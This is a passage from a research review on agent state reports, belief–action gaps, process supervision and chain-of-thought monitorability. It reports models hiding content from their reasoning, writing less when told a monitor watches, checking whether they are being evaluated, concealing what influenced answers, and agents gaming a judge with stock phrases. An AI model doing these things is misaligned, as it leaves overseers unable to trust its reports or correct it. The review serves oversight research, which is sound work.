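We can also test whether perception is the bottleneck by supplying the belief and leaving the agent unchanged. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) does this with a puzzle much like the repair task. A prize is in one of three boxes. The agent can check a box, which multiplies its eventual reward by a discount γ, or commit to one. The best policy is to commit when the most likely box has a probability above γ, and otherwise to check that box.

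| Qwen3-8B | Follows the best policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons first, no probabilities given | 23% | 0.476 |
| Reasons first, probabilities given | 94% | 0.625 |
| Answers without reasoning, no probabilities given | 11% | 0.441 |
| Answers without reasoning, probabilities given | 20% | 0.436 |

Knowing the starting probabilities brought the model close to the maximum average reward of 0.649 when it could reason, but didn't help when it couldn't. In the formula, reasoning makes *a* much larger than *b*, and raising *q* helps only when that is the case.

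The gains were much smaller in more realistic tasks, where Ding and colleagues had to estimate the probabilities. In one task, the model chose between looking up a fact and answering from memory, and an estimate of how likely it was to know the answer raised the average reward from 0.283 to 0.293. In another, the model had to read data files in an unknown format, and estimates of the likely format based on the file's name raised the reward from 0.229 to 0.240. After reinforcement learning, the reward was 0.268 with the estimates and 0.259 without them. The agent trained without estimates always tested the format first, regardless of the penalty for testing.

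Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, tested unmodified language models in three text-based games with a program that tracks a belief, meaning a probability for each place an object might be. The agent can ask the program where the object is before choosing an action. This improved performance when part of the game was hidden. The researchers wrote the program by hand for each game, so the result shows that an accurate belief can help but doesn't show that a model could learn to produce one. They also cite a study in which agents gained nothing from a perfect simulator of future events because they often failed to consult it or misused its answers.

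Perfect information can also fail to help an agent that hasn't learned to act. In *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (Wong and Campajola, 2026), small networks trained with PPO act as a broker in a simulated market where the best action at every moment can be calculated. With random client orders, the best policy earned 0.13. A standard network that saw every relevant variable earned −7.06, and one with memory earned −39.2. Both networks learned to imitate the best actions fairly closely when given them as examples, so lack of capacity doesn't explain the failure. The researchers suspect the cause is the critic, which was no better than chance at telling which of two nearby actions would earn more.

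Wong and Campajola then hid two variables. A program that estimated them from past trades and applied the known formula still earned almost exactly 0.13, while the trained networks earned −21.7 and −24.1. A good policy with an estimate of the state did far better than a poor policy given the exact state. Some of Allchin's networks showed a milder form of this, representing the state despite earning poor rewards.

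### Useful signals in a changing market

*When Valid Signals Fail* (Yang, April 2026) examines what happens in trading when the information stays the same but conditions change. A language model reads daily news and company filings and turns them into numbers, such as how positive the news is and how much it should matter. A separate PPO agent uses these numbers and share prices to decide what to buy and sell. Yang chose the language model's instructions by how well its numbers predicted the ranking of the shares' future returns, not by how much money the agent made.

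The agent trained on data from 2023 and 2024. The table shows its Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, averaged over five training runs. The first half of 2025 included a market shock caused by tariffs, and the second half was calmer.

| Information besides prices | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| News signals | −0.41 | 1.00 |
| Economic indicators | −0.01 | 1.10 |
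| Both | −0.27 | 1.04 |

News signals seemed to hurt during the shock and help afterwards. Yang suggests that news about individual companies became a distraction when tariffs were moving the whole market. In the formula, a − b would have changed sign, and testing the signals' accuracy in normal times would not have revealed this.

However, when Yang tested differences from the price-only agent, none were statistically significant. Results varied widely between runs. The standard deviation for news signals in the first half was 0.69, larger than the apparent loss of 0.42.

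The signals may also have been weaker than the paper's title suggests. Yang says they had a correlation above 0.15 with returns on new data, but the detailed results, which cover the training period, show average correlations of only 0.01 to 0.04. The larger figures, such as 0.18 and 0.23, are those averages divided by the day-to-day variation in the correlations. When Yang tested the chosen instructions on a new month, February 2025, the equivalent figure was −0.04. The trading agent may therefore have failed to use good information or had little of it to use.

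## Do scored state reports make a model easier to oversee?

A state report can help an overseer find out why an agent failed if the agent acted on what it wrote. In small open models, changing the written reasoning often changes the action, but an agent can also describe its situation correctly and then ignore the description. A perception reward makes reports more accurate but doesn't necessarily make the agent act on them. The newest models can also do more of their thinking without writing it down.

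### Separating bad perception from bad action

When the repair agent fixes the wrong machine, its report shows whether it misread the evidence (attempt 4 in the opening example) or understood the situation and gambled (attempt 3). The outcome alone doesn't distinguish the two. More training in reading inspection results would help only with misreading.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, turn this distinction into a calculation. Let g(s, a) be the value that the agent places on the result of action a in state s. If the agent takes action a, its belief–action gap is

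R = maxₐ′ E[g(s, a′)] − E[g(s, a)]

where the averages use the agent's own belief. A second quantity measures how much the agent would gain from knowing the state for certain:

I = E[maxₐ′ g(s, a′)] − maxₐ′ E[g(s, a′)]

Suppose the repair agent believes there is a 70% chance that C is faulty and a 30% chance that D is, has no time for another inspection, and repairs D. Based on that belief, repairing C was worth 0.7 and repairing D was worth 0.3, so R is 0.4. Knowing which one was faulty would have raised the value of the best repair from 0.7 to 1, so I is 0.3. If the agent had repaired C, R would be zero even if the fault turned out to be in D. The calculation uses the agent's belief without testing it, so the overseer still has to compare that belief with the inspection log.

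Reports are also useful when the agent succeeds. In attempt 2, the agent repaired the right machine by luck, and an overseer could tell this only from its report of even odds.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

The argument for overseeing steps is older than perception rewards for language models. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared training on final answers with training on the steps that lead to them. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and had people check the reasoning behind correct answers. The table gives error rates in percent.

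| Training | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitating human-written solutions | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with a scorer trained on step labels | 12.9 | 3.8 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with a scorer trained on final answers | 12.7 | 3.4 |

The first two models got almost the same number of answers right, but the one trained only on answers more often made a faulty step on the way to a right answer. In one case, it correctly worked out that a man uses six face masks a day, then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and doubled the number to get the right total for two days. The raters often disagreed about what counted as an error. If both raters had to object, the error rate was 7.9% for the model trained only on answers and 4.8% for the other. If one objection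 was enough, the rates were 31.7% and 18.0%.

The last row complicates the case for step labels, because its scorer was trained only on final answers. Uesato and colleagues found that this scorer agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77%. They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer. They also warn that the result may be particular to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer. The repair agent has a 50% chance of success after a reckless gamble, so a scorer trained on its outcomes would learn much less about the agent's steps.

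Uesato and colleagues also argue that feedback on individual actions gives an agent no reason to manipulate its later feedback, since later scores don't affect the reward for the current action. Perception rewards have this advantage only if training also keeps later scores out of the reward for earlier actions. Wang's dark-room agents raised their later prediction scores by choosing where to go.

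Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 800,000 human labels for steps in mathematical solutions. They trained a scorer on these labels and used it to pick the best of many attempts at each problem. The scorer picked a correct solution for 78.2% of a set of harder problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, it picked a correct solution from 100 attempts 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a scorer trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two scorers were trained on different solutions, but the one trained on step labels also did better in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both.

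Lightman and colleagues describe this as a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performs better. But they never used the scorer to train the model that wrote the solutions, so that model could not learn what would score well.

Later work found limits to this approach. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that step scorers usually fail on problems harder than those in these two studies. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on such scores can exploit the scorer's systematic errors. By contrast, *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to judge whether solutions are correct and rewards only the final verdict. The model also gets better at checking steps, much as Uesato and colleagues' scorer did.

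*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a single action by an agent, unlike a step in a proof, is often neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. State reports partly avoid this problem because there is a definite answer to whether B is sound, even when nobody can say whether inspecting B was a good idea.

### Does the report drive the action?

An overseer can test this by changing the report. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces one step of an agent's reasoning with a contradictory one and reruns the agent from that point. For the repair agent, the overseer could change "C or D" to "D" and see whether the agent skips the next inspection. If it inspects anyway, it may have ignored the report, or it may have reread the log and noticed the mistake.

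The results also depend on how the model's reasoning is edited. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that hand-written edits had small and unstable effects on decisions. Results were more reliable when the researchers had the model rewrite the rest of its reasoning many times and chose a version with the desired content. They also counted how many rewrites it took to remove a statement, because models often repeat deleted statements.

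Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, ran such tests on agents that had to archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. Occasional messages said that a file's lock had changed, but not whether the file was now locked, so the agent had to work this out from the history. When Qwen3-8B did not write out its reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file involved a locked one, compared with about 2% when it did.

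The content of the reasoning mattered. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots didn't help, and neither did replacing it with an accurate table of every lock. When Mouseli and Moayedi inserted reasoning from a history in which one lock was different, the agent followed the inserted reasoning even though it contradicted the agent's own history.

Out-of-date reports also influenced the agent. In 75 cases, an earlier note correctly described a file as unlocked, and then a message announced a change that locked it. When Qwen3-8B acted without new reasoning, it moved the locked file 31 times with its old notes in view and 10 times without them. When it reasoned again with the notes in view, it moved the file 21 times. An agent that relies on written reports therefore needs to update them at every turn.

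Asking an agent about the state in a separate question is less informative. Mouseli and Moayedi found that the agent's answer and its action depended on different parts of the prompt. The separate checklists used for image models may have the same weakness.

Okcu and colleagues found a similar separation between belief and action in gpt-oss-20b, which had to fetch a key and reach a goal on a fully visible grid. They estimated the model's beliefs from its internal activity and its values from its choices. Reasoning reduced the average belief–action gap from 0.467 to 0.268, even though the estimated beliefs became less precise. On steps where every belief estimate was correct, a gap of 0.288 remained. These gaps are rough estimates because the estimated values predicted only 45.2% of the model's actions in new states. Three cases show the separation more directly, because the model correctly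 reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

They also interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and forced it to choose an action. Its preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions where the text announced a choice, the preference nearly always settled first, by a median of 523 tokens. Giving the model the beginning of its reasoning from a different decision redirected its action, so the earlier text still had a strong influence. But changes in its reported beliefs didn't consistently explain changes in its preferred action. The model may therefore have already decided what to do when it writes a state report just before acting.

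Training can weaken the influence of written reasons on a model's actions. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) taught a model to choose the better of two actions in the household game ALFWorld. On 400 test pairs, its accuracy was 86.50% with written reasons and 80.75% without them, so the reasons changed at least 23 choices. When the researchers inserted a plausible but wrong reason for the worse action, the original model followed it 81.75% of the time and the trained model 28.25%. The trained model is therefore harder to mislead, but an overseer can't assume that the visible text determined its action.

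Asking the model afterwards what influenced its answer doesn't settle the matter. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted hints into models' reasoning and, when a hint changed the answer, asked the model why. As the title indicates, the models tended not to disclose the hint's influence.

A designer can instead build the dependence into the system. Agent-BRACE, by Singh and colleagues, does this by giving the policy model the belief model's list in place of the full history. If the agent ignores a correct entry in the list, the overseer can look for the fault in the policy model.

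### Does training keep the report informative?

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) gives a necessary condition for monitoring a model through its written reasoning:

I(Z; O | X) > 0

Here X is the prompt, Z is the reasoning and O is the output. The reasoning has to contain information about the output that the prompt doesn't.

A perfect state report fails this condition. If the repair agent always writes the exact posterior, an overseer who could calculate it from the inspection log would learn nothing new from the report. Real overseers have limited time, so an accurate summary of a long log is still useful to them, but they can't tell from it whether the agent will inspect C or gamble. A perception reward trains the agent to report the facts accurately, but how the report relates to the agent's action depends on the rest of training.

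*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a reward for that second connection. The reward makes a model's reasoning more informative about its output, and it needs neither labels nor a judge. Bakker and Anwar tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less informative through earlier training, and monitoring improved in all three. But a model could earn this reward by writing "I will repair C", which predicts the action but leaves out the state. Combining this reward with a perception reward might cover both connections.

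Any reward for written reasoning can also teach a model to write whatever scores well. VAGEN's agents did this when they learned stock phrases that their judge accepted. A program that checks each claim against the simulator's record is harder to fool with phrasing, but it still can't detect when an agent leaves out a fact that nobody thought to score. Scoring only a short report should limit the damage but can't rule it out, because the same weights produce the report and the unscored reasoning.

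The damage may be small when the training is brief or weak. OpenAI accidentally graded some models' written reasoning during reinforcement learning, investigated, and concluded that substantial harm to monitoring was unlikely. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the reviewer would otherwise have had because of the incident.

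### How informative is visible reasoning now?

In late 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found most leading reasoning models "fairly monitorable". Monitoring their reasoning was much more effective than monitoring only their actions and answers, and reinforcement learning at the scale used then did not seem to change monitorability much.

A year later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before their release, concluded in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

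凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any steps. The problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the previous best. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models do this without instructions.

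OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines what makes a model's written reasoning easier or harder to monitor. Models that predict text better after their initial training are also better at reasoning without writing, and some changes in architecture improve this ability too. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes. The study treats unwritten reasoning and control over writing as imperfect measures of monitorability, but predicts that monitoring through written reasoning will get harder as models become more capable.

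These trends limit how far Mouseli and Moayedi's results apply. Their agents had 8 or 9 billion parameters and needed to write to keep track of three or four locks. A model that can solve a 40-minute problem silently could track those locks without writing, and would produce a state report only because the designer asked for one. An overseer could still check the report against the facts, but would have less reason to believe that it guided the action.

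### Where nobody can check the state

Oversight matters most where the state is unknown, but a perception reward can be used only in training where it is known. Sin and colleagues' belief reward made belief lines more exact on tasks outside the training set, but those tasks were also simulations with known answers. Results from mathematics are mixed. Lightman and colleagues' step scorer kept its lead on new exams. All of Uesato and colleagues' models got 60–70% of answers wrong on problems from a different set, and the kind of training made no clear difference.

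A model may also behave differently when it thinks someone is checking. 凤凰网 reports that in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of episodes whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. Both results make accuracy in a simulator weaker evidence of accuracy elsewhere, though neither shows that models report the state less accurately when they believe nobody can check.

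Experts interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) disagreed about whether training a model to be easier to oversee will carry over to real use. Developers could gather some evidence by saving an agent's reports during real work and checking them later, once a customer complains, a shipment arrives or an engineer opens a machine. These checks would cover only the facts that eventually come to light.
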